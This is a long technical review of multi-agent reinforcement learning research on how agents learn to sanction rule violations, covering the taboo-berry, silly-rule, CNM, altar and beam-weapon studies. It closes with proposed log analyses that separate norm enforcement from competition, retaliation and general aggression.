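These tests only partly resolve the worry that Köster and colleagues present them as answering, which is that in the full game everyone's actions affect everyone else's. The empty room controls what the agent faces during the test, but not what it went through in training. A population whose networks happened to learn quickly to recognize objects might both punish early and avoid the poison later, without one causing the other. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the experimenters decided which populations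 would have a taboo, and the populations without one never learned to avoid the poison.

### Practice or information

The term "silly rule" and the idea that such rules can benefit a group come from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which appeared at a conference in 2019. The paper's argument is about what group members can learn about one another.

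In their model, a group has 100 members, each permanently either a punisher or a non-punisher. In every interaction, one member is the potential victim of a rule violation and another is a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change either way. Punishers lose a small amount in each interaction by signaling that they will punish, and everyone can see the signal.

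Ignoring the signaling cost, staying in the group is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers. Members do not know the true share, so they estimate it from the bystanders they have seen. Suppose the true share is 60 percent and a member initially estimates it correctly, but from very little evidence, which the model represents as having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. After the member meets one non-punisher, the estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 40 percent, and leaving starts to look attractive. If the same initial estimate were based on 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, it would drop only to 30/51, or about 59 percent.

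Silly rules let members gather this evidence without risking anything as victims. They add interactions to the important ones, so if nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, a member sees ten times as many bystanders as it would without them. In simulations where members were uncertain and signaling lowered their payoffs only slightly, about 75 percent of groups with many silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. The groups with fewer silly rules that survived lost most of their members first. When the true share of punishers was only 40 percent, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster, which was better for the members because they could expect to lose by staying. When members were already confident about the share, silly rules only lowered their payoffs, and groups with many of them were more likely to shrink.

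These members know all the rules from the beginning and never have to learn how to punish, so a silly rule can help them only by revealing who else will enforce the rules. The agents in the taboo-berry world have to learn punishment as a physical skill, and the silly rule gives them more targets to practice on. If silly rules help by providing information, they should do so whenever members are unsure how well the group enforces its rules, for instance after many newcomers arrive, whereas if they help by providing practice, they should do so mainly while agents are still learning to punish. The benefit in the taboo-berry world appeared only in the middle of training, which fits the practice explanation, although it could also have faded because enforcing a useless rule kept reducing the agents' reward.

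The two studies also define an important rule slightly differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues require that compliance benefits somebody else, whereas the taboo on the poisonous berry protects only the agent that obeys it. Both studies give reason not to read zaps for harmless behavior as a sign of random aggression. Agents in the silly-rule condition punished a harmless meal just as they punished a dangerous one, because a rule forbade it. Researchers have since used arbitrary rules to test whether newcomers can learn a norm they could not have known beforehand. Li and colleagues do this in NormGym, and Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) do it in *Reading the Room* with debates between language models.

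### What the experimenters supplied

The taboo-berry experiments show that agents with no initial concept of a rule can learn to enforce and obey one from only colored pixels and rewards. They also show that separate counts for marked and unmarked targets can track this learning correctly. But Köster and colleagues state in both versions of the study that they have not shown a norm emerging. The environment determined which berries were taboo, put a visible mark on every violator and gave a reward for each correct zap, which the researchers themselves call hefty. In the condition without the marks and this reward, the agents soon learned not to zap.

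Every correct zap brings a net gain of 15 points, so it is instrumental even though it is accurately targeted. An analyst who did not know about the reward could easily misread the zaps. The log would show third parties giving up 20 points to punish one kind of behavior and mostly leaving everyone else alone, much like the outsiders in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments who spent their own money to punish unfair players. Accurate targeting shows that agents respond to a particular deviation, but not why. Whether rewarded punishment can still count as normative depends on the definition, and Leibo and colleagues require only that the pattern of sanctioning be conventional.

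Köster and colleagues say the points agents gain for punishing stand in for any reward, internal or external, that people get from punishing wrongdoers. The 20-point loss could likewise stand in for the disapproval people face when they punish someone who has done nothing wrong. Neither explains where such rewards come from. One possibility the researchers discuss is that people are slightly inclined to punish whatever others punish, and that groups also punish members who fail to do their part. They point to Vinitsky and colleagues, who rewarded agents for punishing in line with the group and left them to work out from one another's zaps what the group disapproves of.

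## Agents that learn from public sanctions what their group disapproves of

In the taboo-berry experiments, the environment set the rule and rewarded agents for enforcing it. Vinitsky and colleagues built an agent, the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), that needs neither from the environment. It learns from the public record of zaps what its group tends to punish, and it receives a small internal reward for punishing the same things. Nothing in the environment makes any behavior right or wrong, so an act is a violation only if the group has punished similar acts before.

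### One round of learning

Each agent has its own policy and its own classifier, two neural networks that share no layers. The classifier takes in an image and produces a number between 0 and 1, which is high if it predicts a zap. A round of learning goes like this:

1. The agents play for 100 steps.
2. For every opportunity to zap, the training program saves what the potential zapper saw. It labels the image 1 if that agent fired at the next step and 0 if it did not.
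3. Each classifier trains on a random sample of 32 images labeled 1 and 1,024 labeled 0, which come from the whole group's opportunities.
4. When an agent has an opportunity to zap, its classifier judges the image from the step before. The policy sees the current image and also receives the classifier's verdict, as a 1 if the output was at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise.
5. If the agent zaps, the training program adds a pseudoreward to its reward. This is +α if the verdict was 1 and −β if it was 0. An agent that holds its fire gets no pseudoreward either way.

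The pseudoreward applies only to enforcement. An agent gets none for planting the right color, so it has to learn to comply from being zapped.

The classifier labels the whole scene, because its input is the zapper's view and nothing in that view marks the intended target. If a free rider and a hard-working planter stand side by side within range, zapping the planter earns the same pseudoreward as zapping the free rider. Some of the zaps that hit conforming agents in a CNM group may therefore happen because agents are standing close together.

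### What counts as disapproval

The classifier learns by reducing a cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If *z* is the label and Ψ(*c*) is the classifier's output for image *c*, the loss for that image is

−*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*)).

When the agent did zap, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

The paper's main text averages this loss over all opportunities. A well-trained classifier would then output the actual frequency of zaps in scenes of each type, and since agents let most opportunities pass, its output would rarely reach 0.5. The appendix instead averages the loss separately over the 32 zaps and the 1,024 non-zaps, then adds the two averages. This gives the zaps as much total weight as the non-zaps, although there are 32 times as many non-zaps. The formula printed in the appendix lacks its minus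 sign.

This changes the meaning of the 0.5 threshold. Let *r* be the overall rate of zaps per opportunity and *q* the rate in scenes of a particular type. With the separate averages, an ideal classifier would output

(*q*/*r*) / [(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)],

which is above 0.5 exactly when *q* is greater than *r*. So a verdict of 1 means that agents zap in such scenes more often than they do on average. If the overall rate is 2 percent, a scene in which agents zap 5 percent of the time gets an output of 0.72, even though they hold their fire in 95 percent of such scenes. A scene with a rate of 1 percent gets 0.33.

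Unless agents zap at exactly the same rate everywhere, some scenes will always be above average, so with this threshold an ideal classifier will always label some scenes as disapproved of. A zap also earns the same pseudoreward, α, whether agents zap in that kind of scene slightly more often than average or ten times as often.

### What a zap is worth

The published values of α and β differ between the two games, and so does the balance between following the group and competing for food. The table shows the zapper's reward for a zap. It doesn't count the step it takes to fire, and its last row is a variant the researchers tried separately.

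| Game | α | β | Approved zap that wins no food | Disapproved zap that wins one item of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest, ordinary berry | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Allelopathic Harvest, favorite berry | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| Clean Up with Start-up Problem | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Clean Up with Start-up Problem, equal values | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

In Allelopathic Harvest, zapping a rival to get a berry can bring a net gain even after the penalty for a zap that goes against the classifier. The agents discount rewards by 1 percent per step of delay, so an ordinary berry still outweighs the penalty if the zapper reaches it within about 90 steps, and a favorite one does within about 160. Many instrumental zaps are therefore still worthwhile, and they enter the public record and become training data for everyone's classifier.

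In Clean Up with Start-up Problem, a zap that the classifier disapproves of has to gain the agent more than two apples to be worthwhile. Freezing a rival for 25 steps might achieve that when apples are plentiful, but because of the penalty, most instrumental zaps are worthwhile only if the classifier approves of them.

An α of 0.2 is small next to the reward for a berry, but large relative to what agents earn per step, because berries are scarce. At the ripening rate in the paper's appendix, which is half that of Melting Pot 2.0, the average agent in an evenly mixed field earns about 0.01 points per step from eating, so one approved zap is worth what it earns from eating in roughly 20 steps. In a field of a single color that the agents like, a zap is worth about six or seven steps.

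So CNM agents have a good private reason to punish, and this design largely removes the second-order free-rider problem. The model can show how agents already motivated to punish with the group come to agree on a target, but not where that motivation comes from. Vinitsky and colleagues assume it in both people and their agents.

### How a chance difference becomes a rule

Early in training, agents zap more or less at random. Suppose they happen to zap at 2.2 percent of opportunities when a grey agent is in view and at 1.8 percent otherwise, for an average of 2 percent. An ideal classifier would give the scenes with grey agents an output of about 0.52, just enough for a verdict of 1. Agents now gain α for zapping in those scenes and lose β for zapping elsewhere, so the gap between the two rates grows. The classifiers then have a clearer pattern to learn from in the next stretch of play, and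 free riders begin to be zapped often enough to learn that being grey lowers their reward.

Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. They compared CNM groups with groups of ordinary agents that used the same learning algorithm without the pseudoreward, in 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of Clean Up with Start-up Problem. In Allelopathic Harvest, the CNM groups raised the dominant color's average share above 50 percent, measured in the second half of each episode. They also collected more reward than the ordinary groups. In Clean Up, they concentrated on one type of pollution and again collected more reward. These totals exclude the pseudoreward and include points lost to zaps, so the groups gained more from the extra food than they lost to punishment. The gains did not come from less zapping, since the number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose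 in Clean Up.

An average share of just over 50 percent is a modest result by itself. A plant's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of plants of its color, so the field's total yield is proportional to the sum of the squared shares. If the shares are 50, 25 and 25 percent, the field yields only an eighth more than an evenly mixed one. If they are 90, 5 and 5 percent, it yields almost two and a half times as much. A few very successful runs can therefore account for most of the gain, and the runs did vary a great deal. Some came close to a field of one color and then hardly changed. Most of the change in planting came in the first 100 million steps, after which one run fell back into complete free riding and a few others shifted slightly.

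The researchers tried three pairs of values for α and β in Allelopathic Harvest and two in Clean Up, but did not tune the underlying learning algorithm. This may have slightly favored CNM. Independent confirmation would help, but *Meltingpot initial trials*, an attempt to rebuild CNM with a simpler learning algorithm, is still marked as work in progress.

### Fields of blue berries

Some CNM groups filled their field with blue berries, which no agent prefers and which are worth only 1 point to everyone. If a group happens to plant blue early on and punish free riders, the classifiers learn to label blue planters as approved, and the group settles on planting blue.

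A blue field is still much better than no agreement. If agents eat whatever ripens and an entirely blue field gives a reward of 100, an evenly mixed field gives about 44, because far fewer berries ripen, and an entirely red or green field gives 150. Switching from blue to red would double the reward of half the agents and, once the whole field had changed, leave the others' reward the same. But a single agent that starts planting red in a blue field slows the ripening, and others may zap it for doing so. Some of the mostly blue fields drifted slightly late in training, perhaps because no agent preferred blue.

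The blue fields show that CNM does not select norms for their benefits. The pseudoreward depends on agreement with past punishment, not on how well the group is doing. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that there may be games in which their agents would only ever arrive at harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modeling human societies, since people also uphold norms that hurt them. They add that enforcing even a useful norm takes effort, which may not always be worth it.

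The same feedback could also produce an unfair norm. In both games an agent can change its color by changing what it does. If colors were fixed, and agents happened to zap one color slightly more often at first, the feedback could turn this into lasting punishment of agents that can do nothing to avoid it. The classifier would predict those zaps just as accurately.

Collective reward is therefore a poor guide to whether a group has a norm. A group with a strictly enforced blue norm could earn less than a group with a weakly enforced green one.

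### Why the classifier has to stop learning

Partway through training, the researchers freeze the classifiers by setting their learning rate to zero. The policies keep learning, so agents may still change how often they punish or comply, but what the classifiers label as deserving punishment stays fixed.

The paper is inconsistent about when the classifiers were frozen. The main text gives 50 million steps, but the appendix lists 50 million for Clean Up with Start-up Problem and 100 million for Allelopathic Harvest. The appendix is probably right, because the researchers report that they tried only 100 million in Allelopathic Harvest when choosing these settings.

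The discrepancy affects how to interpret one result from Allelopathic Harvest, the environment the main text is discussing when it gives the 50 million figure. The classifiers there remained accurate after the freeze, which the researchers take as a sign that the norm did not drift much. But if the freeze came at 100 million steps, the classifiers were still learning for the first 50 million steps of the supposedly frozen period, so their accuracy during those steps can't show whether the norm drifted. By 100 million steps, most groups had also finished changing what they planted.

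The researchers tested the effects of freezing and other parts of the design by changing them in Clean Up with Start-up Problem, with ten runs for each change. When the classifiers never froze, collective reward rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell again. The other two changes were less harmful. Groups that learned only from sanctions they had seen or experienced themselves still did better than ordinary agents, as did groups with α and β both set to 0.9, which lost only a little reward.

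The test with equal values removed the extra weight on the penalty and made a disapproved zap profitable again if it led to an apple within about ten steps. The groups still did well, so CNM does not seem to need a penalty large enough to make every disapproved zap unprofitable.

Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why the classifiers have to freeze, but they suggest two possible reasons. One is that free riding disappears faster than punishment, so agents that still fire at random mostly hit cooperative agents, and the classifiers learn from this to recommend punishing cooperation. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned when examples of it stop appearing. Once nobody free rides, the classifiers get no new examples of free riders being zapped. They stop classifying free riding as disapproved, and it returns.

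The threshold makes the first explanation more plausible. Once deviators are gone, the average zapping rate is the rate against cooperators, and some scenes with cooperators will exceed it. Suppose agents zap at random at 1 percent of opportunities overall but at 1.5 percent when two cooperators stand close together. The classifier would then mark standing close together as disapproved, and agents would receive pseudoreward for punishing it.

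To separate the two explanations, researchers could save images of free riders and cooperators from early in training and periodically test a classifier that is never frozen on them. If the classifier forgets, its output for the free riders should fall, whereas if it learns from misdirected zaps, its output for the cooperators should rise. Researchers could also keep mixing old examples into the training data, which should prevent forgetting but would only dilute the effect of the misdirected zaps.

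### What an accurate classifier has learned

The researchers measure the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of zaps and the share of non-zaps that a classifier predicts correctly. A classifier that always predicts "no zap" therefore scores 50 percent, however rare zaps are. The CNM classifiers quickly reached a high balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy passed 90 percent in the trial runs the researchers used to choose when to freeze the classifiers, so their high accuracy at that point is partly a result of that choice.

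A balanced accuracy of 90 percent still permits many false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 opportunities lead to a zap, a classifier that is right about 90 percent of the zaps and 90 percent of the non-zaps will flag 180 of the zaps, but also 980 occasions when nobody fired. Only about 16 percent of the scenes it flags as disapproved led to a zap.

Accuracy also doesn't show what the classifier is responding to. Because a single image is enough for the classifier to succeed, Vinitsky and colleagues infer that the groups' first pattern of punishment must be simple. For example, agents may be zapping others of a particular color, or whoever might compete with them for a visible berry. Zapping by color could be the beginning of a norm against planting that color or against free riding, but zapping rivals is ordinary competition. A classifier that detected only a rival near a ripe berry could be highly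 accurate without distinguishing planters from free riders.

The pseudoreward could then sustain the competitive pattern, because agents would get α for zapping rivals near berries even when they could not reach the berry themselves. The competition would become a shared pattern of punishment that agents uphold partly because the others do.

Editing the images would help tell these cases apart. An analyst could change only the target's color in a saved scene and see whether the classifier's output changes, then restore the color, remove the ripe berries and check again. If the output depended on the color and hardly at all on the berries, that would suggest the classifier has learned something about deviation.

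CNM agents also help make their own classifiers accurate. They gain reward for zapping where the classifier predicts a zap and lose reward for zapping elsewhere, so their behavior moves toward the prediction. The researchers saw that this pseudoreward made accuracy converge rapidly in training.

Experiments with language models suggest that a learner can follow a norm well and still mistake unrelated habits for part of it. Wynn and colleagues set up debates in which two established agents refused to share their reasoning with a newcomer unless its answers followed a hidden style rule. Some established agents also had habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the rule best tended to copy the most. When the researchers limited answers to 200 words and gave the established agents wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet, the newcomers did not become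 more selective. With the strongest model, both their rule-following and their accuracy on the debate questions fell by more than half.

Recognizing violations also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid them. Li and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether another agent's move would break a hidden rule. Its judgments improved, but when it had to learn an unfamiliar rule and act on it, neither it nor the untrained model completed any task without a violation. Training it to choose permitted moves as well raised its success rate to 13.7 percent. CNM also separates these skills, since its classifier guides punishment and its agents learn to comply by being zapped.

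### Systems that build on the idea

CNM needs a public record of every opportunity to punish, and each agent has to work out the group's standard from it. *Altared Environments*, a 2024 workshop paper by Rakshit Trivedi, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, instead uses an altar that displays the standard. It treats the altar as an example of normative infrastructure, the public institutions that tell members of a group what to punish. The altar is a three-by-three patch of cells in the middle of Allelopathic Harvest that shows the approved berry color. When an agent steps on it, the picture enters a memory slot that the agent can consult from then on. At first the agent has no way of knowing that the picture is related to zapping.

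The environment rewards each correct zap with 10 points, 50 times the pseudoreward in CNM's version of the game. The researchers compared groups that had an altar with hidden-rule groups, which received the same rewards but had no altar. They also trained groups that could zap for free but received no reward for it, and these groups never settled on a color. *Altared Environments* reports that the altar groups earned more than the hidden-rule groups throughout training, not counting the rewards and penalties for zapping others. The altar groups were also closer to an all-red field at each stage the researchers examined, and by the 400th round of training most of their members had stopped free riding and planting other colors.

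However, the altar showed red in every episode. An agent could therefore learn to zap everyone who was not red without connecting the rule to the altar, as the hidden-rule agents did to some extent. The results show that groups with an altar did better, but not that their agents could read a norm from it. Changing the color between episodes would test this, and the researchers propose such changes as future work.

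In the groups without payments, free zapping alone did not produce agreement. In the groups with a hidden rule, a consistent reward for zapping everyone who was not red produced an almost entirely red field. Almost any consistent target for rewarded punishment seems able to pull a group toward one color. CNM adds a way for the group to arrive at that target on its own.

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) also criticize CNM, pointing out that real sanctions are often private, so a learner may see too few of them to train a classifier. Their agent, which runs on the language model GPT-4, learns which authority the group obeys so that it can take its rules from that authority. It lives in a farming village where one or more chieftains announce at the start of each round which fruit to harvest. The other villagers follow a fixed script, and their sanctions are spoken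 criticisms.

Before acting, the agent predicts whether the villagers would criticize each possible action and whether each chieftain would. It gives every chieftain a weight and adjusts it with the Weighted Majority Algorithm, a standard method that reduces the influence of advisers who are wrong. A chieftain quickly loses influence if its announcements do not match what the villagers criticize. If each mismatch halved its weight, for example, three would leave one eighth of it.

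In one experiment, a single chieftain told everyone to pick apples, and the villagers ignored the order and criticized anyone who obeyed it. With only one other villager, the new agent still often picked apples. With five, it almost entirely stopped, while a simpler agent without the extra machinery kept picking them. In the other experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains. The new agent followed that chieftain in at least 90 percent of its harvests in every setting, while the simpler agent often did not. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times and measured behavior after four to eight rounds. The villagers' norm was fully formed before the agent arrived, so these experiments test whether an agent adopts an existing norm, whereas CNM groups have to form one.

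A more radical change is to drop the separate classifier. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an agent as a network that completes patterns, as a language model continues a text, starting from its memories. Some of these memories are of sanctions, including sanctions against other people that the agent has only heard about. The network classifies behavior implicitly whenever it decides what to do next, and the theory's proponents regard CNM's learned classifier as compatible with this view. Such an agent could take in a new sanction by remembering it, without retraining a classifier. But it would have no single output with a threshold for an analyst to inspect, so the analyst would have to present it with many situations and observe its responses to find out what it disapproves of.

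## Ruling out competition, retaliation and general aggression

A zap that hits a deviator may be unrelated to the deviation. The zapper may want a berry that the deviator is about to eat, hit back at an agent that has just zapped it, or zap any agent that comes within range. Deviators may then be zapped more often if they spend more time near ripe berries, zap more often themselves or happen to be near an aggressive agent. The beam in Allelopathic Harvest can serve for either punishment or competition, so the game's design doesn't show why an agent zapped. In the first studies with such beams, researchers assumed that agents used them to compete.

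### Beams as weapons

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. Neither agent gains or loses points from this, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The game has only two players, so there is no third party.

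The researchers measured aggressiveness by the beam-use rate, the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. They varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of play, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when tagged agents stayed out of play longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even agents that weighted future rewards heavily did not learn to attack.

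Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. A rise in firing during training may therefore only reflect agents learning to aim. When both agents were aggressive, they typically took turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples. In a log, this would look like retaliation, even if each agent simply fired as soon as it could.

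A competitive zap can also be worth much more in one version of a game than in another, because the time-out differs. In the 24-player Allelopathic Harvest of *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), a hit removes the target for 200 steps and the beam takes 200 steps to recharge, so one agent could in principle keep one rival out of the game almost permanently. In Vinitsky and colleagues' version, a hit freezes the target for 25 steps.

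Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in an orchard where apples grow back faster the more apples remain nearby, and not at all if none remain. A hit removes the target for 25 steps, again without changing anyone's points. They tracked conflict using "peace", the average number of agents in play at each step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, 120 hits would lower peace from 12 to 9. But the figure would be the same whether every agent was hit ten times or three agents were hit 40 times each and missed the whole episode.

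Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, agents got better at finding apples and stopped using the beam, so peace rose. They then harvested so efficiently that they stripped the orchard halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered. Agents had learned that removing a rival with the beam left more apples for them, and they did this increasingly often, even when apples were fairly plentiful. This kept enough agents out of the orchard for the apples to grow back. The total harvest slightly passed its original level, while peace steadily declined. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

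A group can therefore become more productive as its members zap more, even if it has no norm against overharvesting. In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent kept the other eleven out of a small territory and harvested sustainably there, while they generally depleted the rest of the map. Every zap hit one of those eleven, so a table of zaps by the target's behavior could make the group appear to strictly enforce a conservation rule.

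Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced the time-out with a fine. A hit costs the zapper 1 point and the target 50, but the target stays in the game, so the zapper does not get the apples to itself. Some of the agents had an internal penalty for earning less than others, as a simple model of envy. In a group of *N* agents, an envious agent *i* loses

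α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0)

at every step. Here *e* is an agent's recent reward, with older rewards counting for less, and the sum runs over all the other agents. With five agents and α = 5, the value that worked best, the envious agent loses 1.25 points per step for each point by which another agent is ahead. A 50-point fine can wipe out that lead and is easily worth the 1 point it costs.

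In Harvest, a game much like Perolat and colleagues' orchard, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, although the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. Envy did not help in Clean Up, because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. Groups in that game did better when all five agents had a penalty for earning more than others, which modeled guilt. Two of the five then cleaned consistently.

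The envious agent responds to wealth. It fines overharvesters because they are ahead in the short run, but it would also fine an agent that was ahead through luck. Hughes and colleagues suggest two more ways that fines could fall mainly on overharvesters without the agents sharing a standard of behavior. Agents that keep away from the one handing out fines may harvest less as a result, and agents that fine others may spare each other for fear of retaliation.

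Researchers still often interpret beams as weapons. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes firing in Gathering as attacking rivals to monopolize apples. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) interprets a rise in zaps as defection in the game CleanUp-Lite. The study's new agents landed about 3,300 zaps during training when they played each other. When a "switching" variant played against an agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the number rose to about 12,000, though this varied widely across the five runs.

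However, the PPO agent also cleaned more in that pairing than in the other two the study compares. An analyst who expected to find punishment could argue that the switching agent was zapping its partner for not cleaning. Total counts can't distinguish between these interpretations, but comparing the switching agent's zap rates when its partner had and had not been cleaning could.

### Learners that punish partners and strangers

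In the experiments by Dasgupta and Musolesi, agents have no food to compete for. Five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, the partners (direct punishment), randomly chosen outsiders (third-party punishment) or both decide whether to punish. The researchers ran each experiment 20 times, with 2,000 episodes of ten rounds in each run.

When one agent punishes another, the punisher loses 10 points and the target loses 3. In one version, the punisher gets 7 points back if the target defected, for a net loss of 3. No group learned to punish or cooperate in this version, even when agents could choose partners by reputation. In the other version, the punisher gets 12 points back, for a net gain of 2, and all types of groups learned to cooperate. So these agents learned to punish only when they directly gained points by doing so. Even indiscriminate punishment is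 profitable in the second version if more than five in six targets are defectors, so an aggressive agent in a very uncooperative group would look like one that punishes only defectors.

Groups with direct punishment punished a lot at first, and often punished cooperators. From about episode 140 they learned to direct nearly all their punishment at defectors, and around episode 350 cooperation rose quickly. Groups with third-party punishment were better at targeting defectors at first and ended with more cooperation, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Since punishment reduces reward, the groups with direct punishment ended with more total reward than those with third-party punishment. Groups that used both kinds cooperated soonest and most, but earned the least.

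Third parties were therefore not consistently fairer than victims. But the researchers measured fairness by the share of punishments that hit defectors, which also depends on how common defection is. Suppose agents punish 80 percent of defections and 2 percent of cooperative choices. If half of all choices are defections, 98 percent of punishments hit defectors. If only 5 percent are, the share falls to 68 percent, even though the agents punish at the same rates. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that groups with third-party punishment were slower to learn to punish justly, but this may be partly because these groups had fewer defectors left to punish.

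During training, their agents also make at least 20 percent of their punishment decisions at random, so that they keep exploring. Counts that include these decisions will contain accidental punishment of about one cooperative act in ten. An analyst looking for aggression in any game should turn off such exploration before recording.

Revenge can't explain why these agents punished cooperators, though it is a likely motive among people. When an agent decides whether to punish, it sees only the two players' last moves, not who has punished it before.

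### People who punish cooperators

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment in 16 cities, with 1,120 undergraduates in total. In each of ten rounds, each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributing a token raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own. After seeing what the others had given, each member could assign up to ten deduction points to each of them. Each point cost the punisher one token and the punished member three, as in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments.

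The researchers define antisocial punishment as punishing a member who gave at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in some cities, while in others people punished such members as harshly as those who gave less. Average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the tokens and were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish did not significantly change cooperation.

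To test for revenge, Herrmann and colleagues examined whether people punished more antisocially after receiving more punishment in the previous round, holding the contributions of punisher and target constant. People did so across all the cities, and the effect was highly significant in seven individual cities. Participants never learned who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to retaliate against. A log of zaps records who zapped whom, which allows a more direct test.

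A group that punishes cooperators may still have a norm. Herrmann and colleagues also consider conformity as a motive, which could lead people to punish anyone who departs from what the group does, including someone unusually generous. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled how many players cooperated. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, whereas a desire to punish nonconformists should have led to less. But the study used pairs, and the researchers note that most evidence for punishing nonconformists comes from larger groups.

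An analyst of zaps should record separately whether the zapped agent departed from the group's usual behavior and whether it harmed the group. When CNM agents settle on planting blue berries, an agent that zaps a red planter may be enforcing a norm even though red berries would have been better for the group.

### Checking the log for other motives

To check for competition, the analyst can compare zap rates with and without contested food in reach. Food could count as contested if the zapper and the target could both get to the same ripe berry within five steps, for example. The following invented numbers come from a group whose free riders spend most of their time near ripe berries:

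| Target | Contested food in reach? | Opportunities | Zaps | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free rider | yes | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| planter | yes | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| free rider | no | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| planter | no | 800 | 16 | 2% |

These agents zap free riders more often than planters because they are competing for berries. Overall, they zap free riders at 10 percent of opportunities and planters at 4 percent, but the rates are identical once food is taken into account. If they had still zapped free riders more often when no contested food was in reach, competition for a particular berry could not have been the reason.

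The zapping could still be a slower kind of competition. An agent with a territory in Perolat and colleagues' orchard benefits from driving out an intruder before the two approach the same apple. An analyst can check for this by seeing whether zaps cluster in places that one agent occupies most of the time. A stronger test is to change the beam so that a hit takes points from the target but does not remove or freeze it, as in Hughes and colleagues' games. Zapping would then no longer give the zapper time alone with the food. If the group still learned to zap deviators, it would be harder to explain the zapping by competition.

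Planting the wrong color is usually a better test case than free riding, because free riders by definition spend their time eating, so agents that zap them may just be competing for berries. Wrong-color planting also allows a check on self-interest. In a mostly green field, agents that prefer green berries have a private reason to stop red planters. If agents that prefer red zap red planters just as often, they are acting against their own color preference, although they still benefit from faster ripening.

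To check for retaliation, the analyst can compare how often agents zap targets that recently zapped them with how often they zap other targets. The time window has to be longer than the period for which a hit immobilizes an agent. If that period is 25 steps, looking back only 20 steps would miss every case of retaliation. The analyst can also check whether agents zap a target more after it has zapped somebody else. Such a reaction from third parties could mean that the group disapproves of some zaps.

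The analyst can detect general aggression by calculating the zapping rates separately for each zapper. Suppose one agent zaps everyone it meets, the other fifteen almost never zap, and the deviators tend to plant near the aggressive one. The group as a whole will zap deviators more than conformers, though no agent distinguishes between them.

### One regression for all three explanations

These explanations overlap, since a free rider near a berry may also have just zapped someone. A logistic regression can estimate each one while holding the others constant. It models the probability *P* of a yes-or-no outcome through the log of the odds, *P*/(1 − *P*). With one row per sanctioning opportunity, the model is

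logit *P*(*i* zaps *j*) = *a*ᵢ + *b*(deviation) + *c*(contested food) + *d*(prior zap by *j*) + *e*(distance).

Deviation, contested food and prior zap are 1 or 0, and distance is the number of cells between the two agents.

| Coefficient | What it would show |
|---|---|
| *a*ᵢ | how readily agent *i* zaps a conformer when there is no contested food and no prior zap |
| *b* | how much more agents zap a deviator in otherwise similar circumstances |
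| *c* | how much more they zap when food is at stake |
| *d* | how much more they zap an agent that has recently zapped them |
| *e* | how zapping changes with distance, for instance because close targets are easier to hit |

This analysis is a proposal, and none of the studies described here fitted this model to zaps, although Herrmann and colleagues' test for revenge is a precedent for the prior-zap term. Fitted to the table of free riders and planters without the other terms, the model would give *b* = 0 and *c* = 1.9, so contested food would multiply the odds of a zap by 6.7. If *b* were 1, deviating would multiply the odds by 2.7 and raise a 2 percent chance of a zap to about 5 percent.

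A large *c* or *d* does not rule out a norm, because agents can compete and retaliate while also punishing deviations. If *b* falls to around zero when the other terms are added to the model, that counts against a norm. *d* can also be negative, if agents avoid zapping those that might zap them again.

The model also assumes that deviation has the same effect with and without food nearby. If agents punish deviators only when they can take the deviators' berries, *b* will average a strong effect with no effect. Adding an interaction term between deviation and contested food would reveal this.

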